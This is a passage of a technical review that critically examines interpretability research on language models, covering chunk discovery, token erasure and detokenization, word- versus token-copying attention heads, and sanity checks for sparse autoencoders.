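Wu and colleagues used untrained networks as a null baseline for the reflection hypothesis. Over ten runs, they compared trained and untrained networks on sequences in which the words CDAB, AB and ABCD appeared among Es. The untrained networks' activity was more regular. The trained networks had more distinct states and a larger dictionary of recurring chunks, and the algorithm divided their activity into about as many pieces as there were words in the sequence.

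Regular activity is therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything. Wu and colleagues conclude that training creates additional states so that the network can distinguish contexts that call for different predictions. Their main example compares AB on its own, which E should follow, with the AB at the start of ABCD, which C should follow. This pair cannot show the effect, because a network that processes letters from left to right has received the same letters in both cases when it reaches B, so it can only give some probability to each continuation. It can distinguish both from the AB at the end of CDAB, where the preceding letters are different.

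The trained networks' dictionaries were also larger than the true vocabulary. A network might have several chunks for one word, although Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the larger size could also be an artifact of using too many clusters. Counting states doesn't show whether the extra ones affect predictions. Training may just have made the network's memory fade more slowly, which would leave more distinct traces of earlier letters, some useful and some not.

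Another experiment has a similar limitation. Wu and colleagues built vocabularies with increasing numbers of levels by joining old words into new ones. As the levels increased, the algorithm found more and larger chunks in the networks' activity, but it would probably have done so in the letters too.

### Swapping hidden states

Interventions could provide better evidence, and Wu and colleagues used a kind of patching they call grafting. They began with a network that had just read A after E and was predicting B. They replaced its hidden state with the state for A, B or C, and gave it the letter B, C or D to read. The network then predicted C, D or E.

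These three predictions are consistent with the grafted states carrying the network's place in the word, but a network that used only the current letter, and not its old state, would make them too. In these sequences, B is always followed by C, C is always followed by D, and D at the end of a scattered word is normally followed by E. Because the swap changed the letter along with the state, it does not isolate the state's contribution. A clearer test would keep the letter fixed and use words such as CDAB and ABCD, in which what follows B depends on what came before it.

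A network might learn only which letter follows which. It would still pass through the same sequence of states each time ABCD appeared, and a look-up table would decode that sequence perfectly, even though nothing in the network treated ABCD as one item. This possibility resembles the alternative account of chess memory, in which players store links between pairs of pieces rather than chunks.

In a more ambitious transfer experiment, Wu and colleagues trained two identical networks on the words ABCD, GHI and JKLMN, scattered among Es, and then trained both on a new word, ABCDLMN, made from parts of the old ones. One network learned without help. In the other, whenever D arrived, the experimenters replaced the network's state with the average state that follows J and paired it with the letter K. L follows JK in the old vocabulary, so the network predicted L instead of E. This network did better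 on the new sequence than the one trained without help.

Wu and colleagues conclude that grafting can force a network to reuse learned words in a new combination. But the networks already knew that B follows A and M follows L, so the only unfamiliar step in the new word was from D to L, and the experimenters supplied the answer at that step. K is also always followed by L in the old vocabulary, so K alone might have been enough without the grafted state. Comparing this network with an unaided one therefore cannot show how much of the benefit came from the grafted state.

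Even if every one of these swaps had a clean control, they would still replace the whole hidden state, all 12 numbers at once. Earlier letters can influence a recurrent network's later predictions only through that state, so copying the complete state from another run must reproduce what that run would have done with the same next letter. Copying an average state tests whether the averaging lost anything important. Neither kind of swap shows whether a subset of the neurons works as a unit, or whether the states for A, B, C and D belong together.

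There is also reason to doubt that the individual digits in this network's strings mean much. The network applies no nonlinear function to its state, so we can rotate the state's axes by any orthogonal matrix Q and adjust the weights to compensate. The matrix A becomes QAQᵀ, B becomes QB, b becomes Qb, and the output weights that read the state are multiplied by Qᵀ on the right. The new network makes exactly the same predictions on every sequence, but its neurons have different values, and clustering them one by one can give different strings and a different number of distinct states. This network has no equivalent of the ReLU that made one set of axes preferable to another in the first section's two-coordinate example.

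### Population averaging

Clustering thousands of neurons separately is expensive, so for language models Wu and colleagues used a second method, population averaging. The researcher chooses a word, such as "cheese", and marks every place where it occurs in a training passage. The method then has four steps:

1. Average each neuron's activation over all the marked places.
2. Keep the neurons whose activation stays within a tolerance of their average at every marked place. These form the set C.
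3. Set Δ to the largest deviation from the average, measured over C, at any marked place.
4. Repeat with 40 tolerances, starting at 2 and shrinking by a fifth each time to about 0.0003, and keep the one that best separates marked from unmarked places in the training passage.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and on three occurrences of "cheese" their activations are (0.9, 0, 0.3), (1.0, 0, −0.5) and (1.1, 0, 0.8). The averages are 1.0, 0 and 0.2. With a tolerance of 0.2, the method keeps the first two neurons and drops the third, which varies too much. The largest squared deviation over the remaining two is 0.01, and dividing by d = 3 gives Δ ≈ 0.003. If another word has the activations (0.1, 0, 0.4), its squared deviation over the same two neurons, divided by three, is 0.27. This is above Δ, so the method correctly leaves the word out.

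The second neuron is part of this chunk, yet it may be zero on every word in the language. The method selects neurons that are steady when the word occurs, and does not require them to behave differently on other words. Shrinking the tolerance to 0.05 would leave only the second neuron, and the detector would then fire whenever that neuron is zero. The search over tolerances avoids this because it counts false alarms, but it can choose only among sets of neurons selected for steadiness, so being in C is little evidence that a neuron has anything to do with cheese.

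The detector also cannot miss an occurrence in the training passage. Δ is the largest deviation among those occurrences, so they all fall inside the ball whatever the tolerance. Only the false positives can vary on that passage, although Wu and colleagues describe the search as maximising true positives while minimising false positives. The results that matter are therefore those on new text.

### Detecting words in LLaMA-3

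Wu and colleagues fitted the detectors for "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" on one passage and tested them on another. The detectors found most occurrences in the test passage with few false alarms, and distinguished the three words. They worked better in earlier layers than in later ones. A similar test on the 100 most frequent English words gave better results for words with a specific meaning than for prepositions. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may have several patterns for one preposition, depending on context, and that averaging blurs them.

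The test passage was similar to the training passage. Both are short essays praising cheesecake that describe cheese and cake as a "match made in heaven" and contain a sentence beginning "Every bite of cheesecake reminds us". A detector that had learned something about this style of writing would have had few chances to make a mistake.

We should expect detection to succeed for a more basic reason. Before the first layer, a transformer looks up a fixed vector for each token, and this vector is the starting value of the residual stream. Wu and colleagues point out that detection at this stage is usually perfect, because the activity is just the token's vector. Later layers add more and more to this vector, but it remains part of the sum. The May experiments used activity from the residual stream, so detecting "cheese" at the token where the model has just read "cheese" shows that the word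 can be decoded there. This is little evidence about whether later layers use the word in that form. The decline in detection from early to late layers is also what we would expect if the added material obscured the original vector.

Wu and colleagues also looked for patterns tied to a word one or two tokens before and after it appeared. They found different patterns for "cheese" as the current word, as a word the model had just read and as an upcoming word. The patterns for remembered and upcoming words involved fewer neurons. The steadiness rule is a simpler explanation for this than sparser storage by the model. The token at the position of "cheese" is always the same, whereas the next one might be "is", "in" or "lovers", so fewer neurons will stay within the tolerance there.

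In slides for the NeurIPS conference, Wu and colleagues report that their chunks decoded "cheese" and "cake" better than the best features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features. They also show chunk results for three other architectures. The comparison with autoencoders favours chunks for reasons that have little to do with whether they are functional units. Population averaging uses the labels to fit a pattern over many neurons, while an autoencoder learns its features without labels, and each feature supplies only one number. A linear probe trained on the same labels would be a closer comparison, but even if it performed better, that would show only that the word can be decoded.

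### A story schema

Words are tied to particular tokens, so a pattern that tracked something more abstract would be harder to dismiss as a response to those tokens. Wu and colleagues looked for such a pattern using short stories in which someone goes to a place that sells food, buys something, goes somewhere to eat it, and reacts. In one, the narrator buys a muffin at a bakery, walks to a park, takes a bite and smiles. The control stories also involve food but follow a different sequence of events. In one of these, the narrator microwaves leftovers and eats them on the couch. There were 33 training stories, split 20 to 13 between the two kinds, and 33 test stories, split 18 to 15.

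Wu and colleagues conclude that chunks encode the abstract outline. No single word defines the outline, and the test stories replace the muffin and the park with other details. But the two kinds of story also differ in vocabulary. In the published examples, the stories that follow the outline contain "bought" or "ordered" and end with an expression of pleasure, while the controls end with the narrator greeting colleagues or scrolling through a phone. A detector could rely on the purchase or the happy ending without representing the sequence of events.

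A better control might keep the same sentences but change their order, just as Chase and Simon's chess experiments kept the same pieces but moved them to random squares. The small number of stories is also a problem. LLaMA-3-8B has 4,096 numbers in each activation vector, so with only 33 training stories, some sets of neurons will separate the two kinds of story by luck. A detector that made no mistakes on the 15 test stories could still have a true error rate of up to about 18%, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

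### Grafting and freezing words

Wu and colleagues also intervened on the word patterns in LLaMA-3. To graft "cheese", they set the neurons in its chunk to their average values at one token of a prompt, then let the model continue writing. To freeze it, they set the same neurons to zero on prompts that would normally lead the model to mention cheese.

In one example, the prompt was a greeting that asked how the model was doing. With "cake" grafted, the model wrote about sweetness and chocolate cake, and with "cheese" grafted, it wrote about cheese. Freezing could make the model avoid the word. The February paper illustrates these effects with individual examples. The later slides add a larger test, labelled N = 100, in which grafting moved the output towards the target for many concepts and prompt types.

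This is good evidence that the grafted values have a causal effect, and better evidence than the swaps in the small networks, since the prompt text stayed the same. An unrelated disturbance would be unlikely to make a language model talk about cheese in particular. It is still unclear whether the chosen set of neurons matters.

Suppose a later step in the model responds to a weighted sum of the activations, with weight wᵢ on neuron i. If hᵢ is the neuron's current value and mᵢ its average value on "cheese", grafting changes the sum by Σ wᵢ(mᵢ − hᵢ) over the neurons in C. Replacing a random half of the 4,096 values would on average give half the effect of replacing them all, which could be enough to change the subject. If information about cheese is spread over many neurons, setting any large group of them to their cheese averages will push the output toward cheese, even if none of them are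 in the chunk.

Wu and colleagues did not graft random sets of neurons of equal size for comparison. Without this control, we can attribute the effect to cheese-like activity but not to the chunk itself. Patching in the activations from a prompt that contains "cheese" would give a similar result.

The missing control matters even more for freezing, because setting many neurons to zero disturbs the model even if they have nothing to do with cheese, and a disturbed model may fail to produce an expected word for many reasons. Useful tests would check whether freezing an equally large random set of neurons suppresses "cheese" as often, and whether the model can still talk about bread when the cheese chunk is frozen.

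If these controls favoured the chunk, they would show that its neurons affect cheese-related output more than other neurons do. Later layers might still use those neurons in several independent groups, with one affecting the topic of the text and another the next word, for example. Grafting the whole set at once would produce the same paragraph about cheese whether the neurons worked as one unit or as several.

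### Chunks found without labels

Population averaging can only find patterns for words or outlines that the researcher has thought of. The third method, unsupervised chunk discovery, starts with a dictionary of K vectors and adjusts them to resemble the model's activations. For each activation vector it finds the most similar dictionary entry, where similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two. Training minimises

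L = −(1/M) Σₘ maxₖ cos(Dₖ, Xₘ),

where M is the number of activation vectors, Xₘ is one of them and Dₖ is a dictionary entry. If the dictionary contained (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activation vector (3, 4) would have cosines of 0.6 and 0.8 with them. Only the larger value counts, so training would turn the second entry towards (3, 4) and leave the first alone.

Wu and colleagues trained a dictionary of 2,000 entries for each layer of LLaMA-3 on sentences from Jane Austen's *Emma*. They then tagged the first 5,000 words of the text by part of speech and found the entry that correlated best with each tag. Some correlations were very strong, especially in earlier layers, and they describe certain entries as purely responsible for a part of speech, such as possessive nouns.

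These correlations need a baseline, since the best of 2,000 entries will look impressive more often than a typical one. Some tags are also nearly equivalent to a single token. If the possessive tag is the one for the ending "'s", an entry that had learned only that token would match it almost perfectly without learning a grammatical category. Wu and colleagues call the chunks candidates for components that process abstract concepts, which is fair. They did not graft or freeze the chunks.

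The entries also leave out much of the activity. In the tenth layer, the cosine between an activation vector and its best-matching entry was typically around 0.5. Squaring the cosine gives the share of the vector's squared length that the entry accounts for, so about three quarters was left over. Later layers may depend on that remainder.

The method assigns each activation vector exactly one entry, even if the vector represents several things. A plural word for a food has to go under an entry for plurals, one for foods, or one for plural foods. The red squares in the first section raised the same problem, since a description with one active unit at a time produced categories that no later step used. The method also assigns entries token by token, so it cannot find units that span several tokens, which Wu and colleagues leave to future work. Population averaging does not solve this either,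 because it uses only the activity on the last token of a multi-token word.

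## Words that span several tokens in language models

A language model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces that often have nothing to do with the word's meaning. For example, the tokenizer of Meta's Llama-2-7B splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*). Names such as "New York" also span several tokens, and knowing the parts isn't enough to work out what they refer to.

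If a model treats a word that spans several tokens as one item, it has to combine activity from several token positions, a process researchers call detokenization. In a transformer language model, information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token of a word is the first position where the model can represent the whole word.

Multi-token words offer a natural test of boundaries inside a network, because we know where the words begin and end without looking at the network. Spaces and lists of names can provide this independent evidence, as relations between pieces on the chessboard did for Chase and Simon.

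### Token erasure

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each probe takes the activation vector at one position in one layer and predicts the token at a fixed offset, from three tokens back to one ahead. They trained the probes on 428,000 tokens of varied text, then tested them on multi-token words in 500 Wikipedia articles and on prompts about well-known subjects, keeping only the prompts the model completed correctly.

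In ordinary text, the probes' accuracy at recovering the current and preceding tokens fell gradually across layers. At the last token of a name or a multi-token word, it fell sharply within the first few layers. At the end of "Star Wars", for example, the probes could soon recover neither "Star" nor "Wars". Feucht and colleagues call this sharp drop token erasure.

The probes recovered the token before a single-token name almost every time, so the drop in accuracy does not come from names as such. The first and middle tokens of longer names showed a much weaker drop. Feucht and colleagues also checked whether the probes had seen too few names in training. Names and other sequences appeared about equally often in the training text, and the drop remained after they removed the few common sequences that were not names.

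### Turning erasure into boundaries

To find individual units, Feucht and colleagues gave every sequence of tokens a score. Let δ(t, i) be the drop, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe at position t gives to the correct token at position t + i. For a sequence of n tokens running from position p to position q, the score is

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σₜ Σᵢ s(t, i) δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n),

where t runs from p to q and i takes the values −2 and −1. The sign s is 1 if the token at t + i lies inside the sequence and −1 if it lies before it. Fading inside the sequence therefore raises the score, and fading across its left edge lowers it.

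Suppose a tokenizer splits "to Calgary" into "to", "Cal", "g" and "ary". Suppose also that the probability drops by 0.8 when a probe at one token of "Calgary" predicts an earlier token of the same word, by 0.6 when the probe at "ary" predicts "ary" itself, and by 0.1 in all other cases.

| Candidate | Sum | Divisor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal, g, ary | 0.6 + 2.4 − 0.3 = 2.7 | 7 | 0.39 |
| g, ary | 0.6 + 0.8 − 1.7 = −0.3 | 5 | −0.06 |
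| to, Cal, g, ary | 0.6 + 2.6 − 0.3 = 2.9 | 9 | 0.32 |

The whole word gets the highest score. An algorithm then divides a document by taking the highest-scoring sequence, discarding any others that overlap with it, and repeating until it has covered the text.

Erasure alone cannot produce a high score. For a two-token sequence, only two of the five terms concern tokens inside it, so erasure there can contribute at most 0.4. "Storm", which Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits in two, scored 0.716 on average, so the tokens before it must have become easier to read between layers 1 and 9. The score measures a contrast between the two sides of a boundary, so it is a boundary effect in the sense used for chess.

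Feucht and colleagues kept the multi-token sequences that the algorithm found more than once in the Wikipedia articles, which left about 1,800 for Llama-2-7B. They compared these with all the multi-token words in the articles and with the names that a standard language-processing program identified.

| Llama-2-7B, Wikipedia | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-token words | 30.6% | 1.6% |
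| Multi-token names | 14.3% | 1.6% |

Just under 45% of the sequences the method identified were words or names, but it missed more than 98% of the words and names in the text. It missed some of them because a sequence had to appear twice to count. The false positives include fragments such as "enn State" and "Sout". It is also hard to judge how good 45% is without knowing what share of random sequences of the same lengths are words or names.

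The method did much worse on Llama-3-8B, where only 5% of the sequences it found were words or names, although average erasure looked similar in the two models. Feucht and colleagues point out that Llama-3's tokenizer has four times as many tokens, so its multi-token units may be longer phrases. The sequences found in Llama-3 included "Gold medalists", which fits this explanation, but also "an unincorpor". They acknowledge that there is no authoritative list of the units a model uses, so a surprising sequence could be a real unit or a mistake.

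### Erasure and pauses

Erasure, like pauses in chess recall, differs clearly on average between the inside of a unit and its edge, but is poor at locating individual boundaries. The segmenting algorithm also has the problem that made the pause method fail in Go. It puts each token in only one group, so it cannot return both "New York" and "New York Times". In one Wikipedia article, the highest-scoring sequence was "Australian Institute", although the full name was "Australian Institute of Sport".

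Using erasure to identify units also assumes that a unit forms at its last token and that the model discards the tokens once it has identified the word. Both assumptions may be false. Feucht and colleagues note that a model may already have identified the Eiffel Tower after "The E" and "iff", so erasure could begin before the last token. An activation vector in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, more than enough to represent both a word and its spelling. A model could therefore treat a word as one unit without erasing anything, which may also help explain the low recall.

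### The inner lexicon

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked directly for the assembled word in a model's activations. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling tokens among them, keeping first tokens first and last tokens last. The nonwords serve as controls, like the random chessboards. At each layer of Llama-2-7B, they classified an item as a word or nonword using the labels of the four labelled items with the nearest activation vectors.

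The classifier performed near chance in the first layers and reached 89% accuracy at layer 13. At the second-to-last token of the longer items, it reached only 61%. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model recognises whole words rather than just registering which tokens often occur together. The control does not fully support this. A nonword contains more unlikely token combinations by its last token than one token earlier, so a signal for unusual combinations would also grow stronger at the end. Nonwords that looked like plausible English showed a similar trend, which makes this explanation less likely.

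To find out which word the vector represents, they split words that normally have their own token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They then looked for the vocabulary entry closest to the activation vector at the last piece. From about layer 8, this was usually the original word, and the share of correct matches peaked at over 80% around layer 15. When typing errors caused the split, the share was about 40%.

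Words that always need several tokens have no vocabulary entry to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues used a kind of patching. They saved the activation vector at the word's last token, inserted it as the input for a single token in a prompt to repeat a word, and had the model generate text. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7B generated every token of the original word in 64% of cases. About 23% of the words could not be recovered from any layer.

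The model's own layers, rather than a probe, decode the vector, so the result shows that the model can use the vector as a word when prompted to. The model may still do something else with the same vector in ordinary text.

### Gone or stored in another form

The erasure and patching results come from the same model at similar depths. Linear probes do badly at recovering a word's earlier tokens from its last position, yet for most words the model can write all of the tokens from that position's vector. The tokens are therefore often recoverable in a form that a linear probe misses. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) reports a similar gap for letters. A linear probe could not extract a token's spelling from its input vector, but a nonlinear probe identified the first letter more than 80% of the time in three of four models.

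Strictly speaking, information about the input is almost never lost. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that under standard conditions two different inputs almost surely produce different activation vectors at the last token. They also searched for collisions in six language models and found none in billions of comparisons. But their proof also covers untrained networks, so it doesn't show what a trained model does with the difference between two vectors, which may be too small for later layers to use. Their method for reconstructing the exact text also needs the vectors from every position. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains, the vectors determine the text, and the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

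A more useful test is whether the model can recover the tokens. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, trained a single input vector to prompt a model to write out a name, given only the activation vector from the name's last token. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, compared with 9% of random three-token spans. About 13% of the names had only one token, which makes the comparison slightly unfair, but these are too few to explain the gap.

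A name's frequency in typical training text mattered more than its number of tokens. This suggests that the vector usually identifies a familiar name, from which the model can produce the spelling. For rare names, the vector often isn't enough, and the model then depends on the earlier tokens, which are still available at their own positions. When Morand and colleagues gave one model the original text as well, it reproduced 93% of names but only 19% of the random spans, although in principle it could have copied both equally easily.

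A probe's failure to recover a word's earlier tokens from its last token is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost them. Erasure is better understood as a change in how one position represents the word.

### How the pieces combine

In each transformer layer, attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and a feed-forward network then transforms the activity at each position separately. Kaplan and colleagues proposed that attention first gathers a word's pieces at its last token and that the feed-forward networks then retrieve the word, as if from a stored list.

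They tested the second step by ablation, again on artificially split words. When they deleted the feed-forward outputs that most resembled the whole word, in about 5% of the layers, the share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of random outputs had little effect. Part of this result follows from the method, because they chose outputs that resembled the word and then measured how much the final vector resembled it.

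A second test avoids this circularity by measuring the model's answers. Llama-2-7B named a country's capital correctly 88% of the time when the country's name was split into two tokens. Deleting the word-like outputs reduced accuracy to 41%, while deleting the same number of random outputs reduced it to 74%. The assembled word therefore matters to later computation, although the random outputs may have differed in size from the word-like ones.

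Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split single-token words into pieces. They measured success by how closely the last piece's vector, near the end of the network, matched the unsplit word's vector. In Llama-2-7B, "po" plus "or" becomes "poor", but "err" plus "or" mostly fails to become "error". They then copied one second-layer attention output at the last piece from the "poor" run into the "error" run, which moved the result towards "poor". Over about 6,400 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap.

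Busigin and Pinter then used pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food". Copying the attention output now closed only 1% of the gap, whereas copying the same layer's feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore carries information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last one. They found the same pattern in all 12 models they tested. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, had already found structure for joining tokens in the first-layer attention weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They did so without running the model on any text.

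Busigin and Pinter also come closest here to showing a boundary effect by intervention. They repeated the attention patch on ordinary pairs of words, such as "the cat" and "a cat". It closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. Information passing between pieces of a word thus had about eight times the effect of information passing between words. This comparison may somewhat exaggerate the difference, because "the" and "a" change "cat" much less than "po" and "err" change "or". Phrases such as "hot dog" would be a harder test.

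They dispute the idea that the feed-forward network looks words up. When they scaled its output from zero to its normal strength, similarity to the whole word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, without the jump they would expect from a lookup. However, they scaled the output after the network had computed it, so even a vector retrieved from a list would have had a gradually increasing effect. Varying the input to the feed-forward network would be a better test.

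Their results cover only words that have a single token of their own, because the experiments compare the split word with the unsplit one. This excludes rare words and most names. The best evidence for those words comes from another experiment by Kaplan and colleagues. They gave Llama-2-7B new vocabulary entries for multi-token words, each based on the vector the model had assembled for the word, and trained only a small adjustment to the new entries. Text from Wikipedia and medical abstracts then needed 10.5% to 14.5% fewer tokens, and the model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell by less than one percentage point. Entries made by averaging the vectors of a word's tokens did much worse, especially in Arabic, where accuracy fell from 53.5% to 21.1%. Later layers can evidently work with one vector in place of several tokens.

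### Copying a meaning and copying the text

The strongest evidence about how later computation uses assembled words comes from attention heads, the units within a layer that each move information between positions. Researchers already knew that some heads copy text from earlier in a prompt one token at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for others that copy whole words.

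Researchers tested individual attention heads using prompts in which a string of random tokens, followed by a multi-token word, appears twice. They took a head's output just before the word's second appearance, patched it into a prompt without the earlier copy, and measured whether the probability of the word's second token rose. A head that copies only the next token should raise the probability of the first token but not the second. Some heads did raise the second token's probability, and their largest effects were at least three times those of any head on random tokens. These heads tended to read from the last token of the word, where the other experiments locate the assembled word.

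Feucht and colleagues then ablated the two kinds of head separately in Llama-2-7B, replacing their outputs with averages.

| Task | Without word-copying heads | Without token-copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translating words, giving synonyms or antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Accuracy collapses |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

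Each ablation damages a task that the other spares, so general disruption cannot explain the pattern. The model can still copy English words after either ablation because both kinds of head can copy them. When the researchers removed 32 token-copying heads and asked the model to copy a sentence exactly, it paraphrased the sentence instead.

The separation was less clean in other models. In OLMo-2-7B, removing word-copying heads also damaged the copying of random tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, removing token-copying heads also damaged translation and synonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but they point out that Pythia had far less training text than the other models, so the two routes may not have fully separated.

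The word-copying heads seem to carry something closer to a meaning than to a string of tokens. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 of these heads while Llama-2-7B was translating a word from Spanish into Italian, and patched them into a run that was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then tended to give the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. As with the cheese pattern in LLaMA-3, the patch moved so many components at once that the result leaves open whether the meaning travels as one item or in several parts.

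Meaning and spelling can also be separated within a single vector. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used the weights of word-copying and token-copying heads to extract the part of a word's vector that each kind reads. They tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, where the result should be closest to Beijing. Accuracy was 80% with the part that word-copying heads read and 47% with the full vector. The part that token-copying heads read worked better for changes of form, such as "code" to "coding".

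*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen3-8B was given short texts containing a name and asked for the name. The researchers blocked the other words in the text from using information from the name, but the position producing the answer could still use it. Almost half the time, the model identified the right person but used different words, such as "George" for "Orwell". Half of the 100 names were single tokens, so this separation between a person's identity and the exact wording of the name does not depend on assembling several tokens.

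These results make it hard to call the vector at a word's last token a single functional unit, because heads that copy meaning can use a multi-token word as one item, but heads that copy text still handle its tokens one at a time.

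## Sparse autoencoder features

Feucht and colleagues needed the weights of attention heads to separate a word's meaning from its spelling. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to divide a layer's activation vectors into parts without examining the components that take them as input. It learns a large dictionary of features from the activations and describes each vector as a sum of a few features.

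### Encoder, decoder and loss

For an activation vector h, the encoder computes a list of feature strengths,

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),

and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The function σ turns most strengths into zero and allows no negative ones. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching row of W_enc determines when that feature is active. A dictionary often has 32 times as many features as the activation vector has numbers. In the simplest version, training minimises

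‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ,

averaged over a large number of activation vectors. The squared term measures the reconstruction error, the sum penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Training also keeps every direction at length one. Otherwise the SAE could escape the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

Later designs enforce sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths on each input and sets the rest to zero, while a BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest strengths across a batch of inputs, so some inputs get more active features than others. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature. A Matryoshka SAE has nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activations on its own.

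The hope that sparsity would reveal a network's true features comes from the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network packs many features into few dimensions and uses only a few at a time. If so, a dictionary that describes every vector with a few active features might match the network's own. In the two-number network described earlier, reconstruction alone cannot distinguish the original axes from the rotated ones, but sparsity sometimes can. Suppose the network has one feature along each original axis and the two are rarely active together, so that typical vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 3). On the original axes, (2, 0) needs one active feature of strength 2. On the rotated axes, it needs two of strength 1.41 each, which raises the sparsity penalty from 2 to 2.83.

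This reasoning assumes that the network's features are the ones that make its activity look sparsest. The red squares discussed earlier are a counterexample, and Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give a similar one. If the colour and shape directions are at right angles and both have strength 1, the sparsity penalty for a blue square is 2 with separate colour and shape features, but √2, about 1.41, with a single combined feature. An SAE with enough features will therefore learn a "blue square" feature.

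Sparsity does not help separate two features that always occur together. No unsupervised method based on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). The loss has no term for how later layers use the activations, so it would not correct a failure to separate them.

### A test with 3,200 known features

To check whether SAEs find the right directions, researchers need activations whose true features they know. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation vector by adding up about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE with ideal settings: 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time.

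They compared explained variance with recovery. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction accounts for, and it equals 1 when the reconstruction is perfect. Recovery is the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest direction in the dictionary.

In the simpler of two settings, where all the true features were active equally often, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs had an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of them. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

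In the more realistic setting, the most common features were active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four SAEs had the same reconstruction score, an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%.

The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 9% of features produce about 59% of all feature activity, so a dictionary can miss most features and still reconstruct fairly well. This may be acceptable for summarizing typical activity, but it is a serious problem for finding rare features, such as a sign that a model is being deceptive.

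The test is demanding because it has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, or one for every five, whereas the main SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a real model had one for every 14. TopK's success in the simpler setting shows that the task was possible, at least when no feature was rare. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike real ones. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true features. With 20 active features allowed, its average best cosine similarity was 0.64, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the others.

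### Random directions on real activations

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether SAEs with random parts could get good scores too. They trained SAEs in the usual way on Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, and on Llama-3-8B, along with three null baselines:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout training. Only the encoder and the biases learn.
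- A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- A frozen encoder keeps random weights that largely fix which inputs activate each feature. The thresholds and the decoder still learn.

To measure interpretability, a language model described a feature from the texts that activated it most. A second copy of the model then used the description to predict which of 100 texts would activate the feature. Half of the texts did, so guessing would score 0.5. For the probing test, a classifier was trained on only the feature that best separated examples of a concept from other texts.

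The causal editing test starts from a statement such as "Paris is in France". The experimenters use a learned rule to choose some of the feature strengths for "Paris" and replace them with those for "Tokyo". If the edit works, the model places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. The score averages how well the edit changes the chosen fact and how well it leaves the others unchanged.

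In the headline comparison, the baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But no single baseline achieved all three scores. The full results for one layer of Gemma show that the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one.

| BatchTopK SAE, Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
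|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

"Match" overstates these results. In 30 comparisons across both models, full training significantly improved explained variance every time, probing 21 times and editing 20 times. Each condition had only three runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the scores are equal. In a later layer of Gemma, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing, so the test could hardly have distinguished a good dictionary from a bad one.

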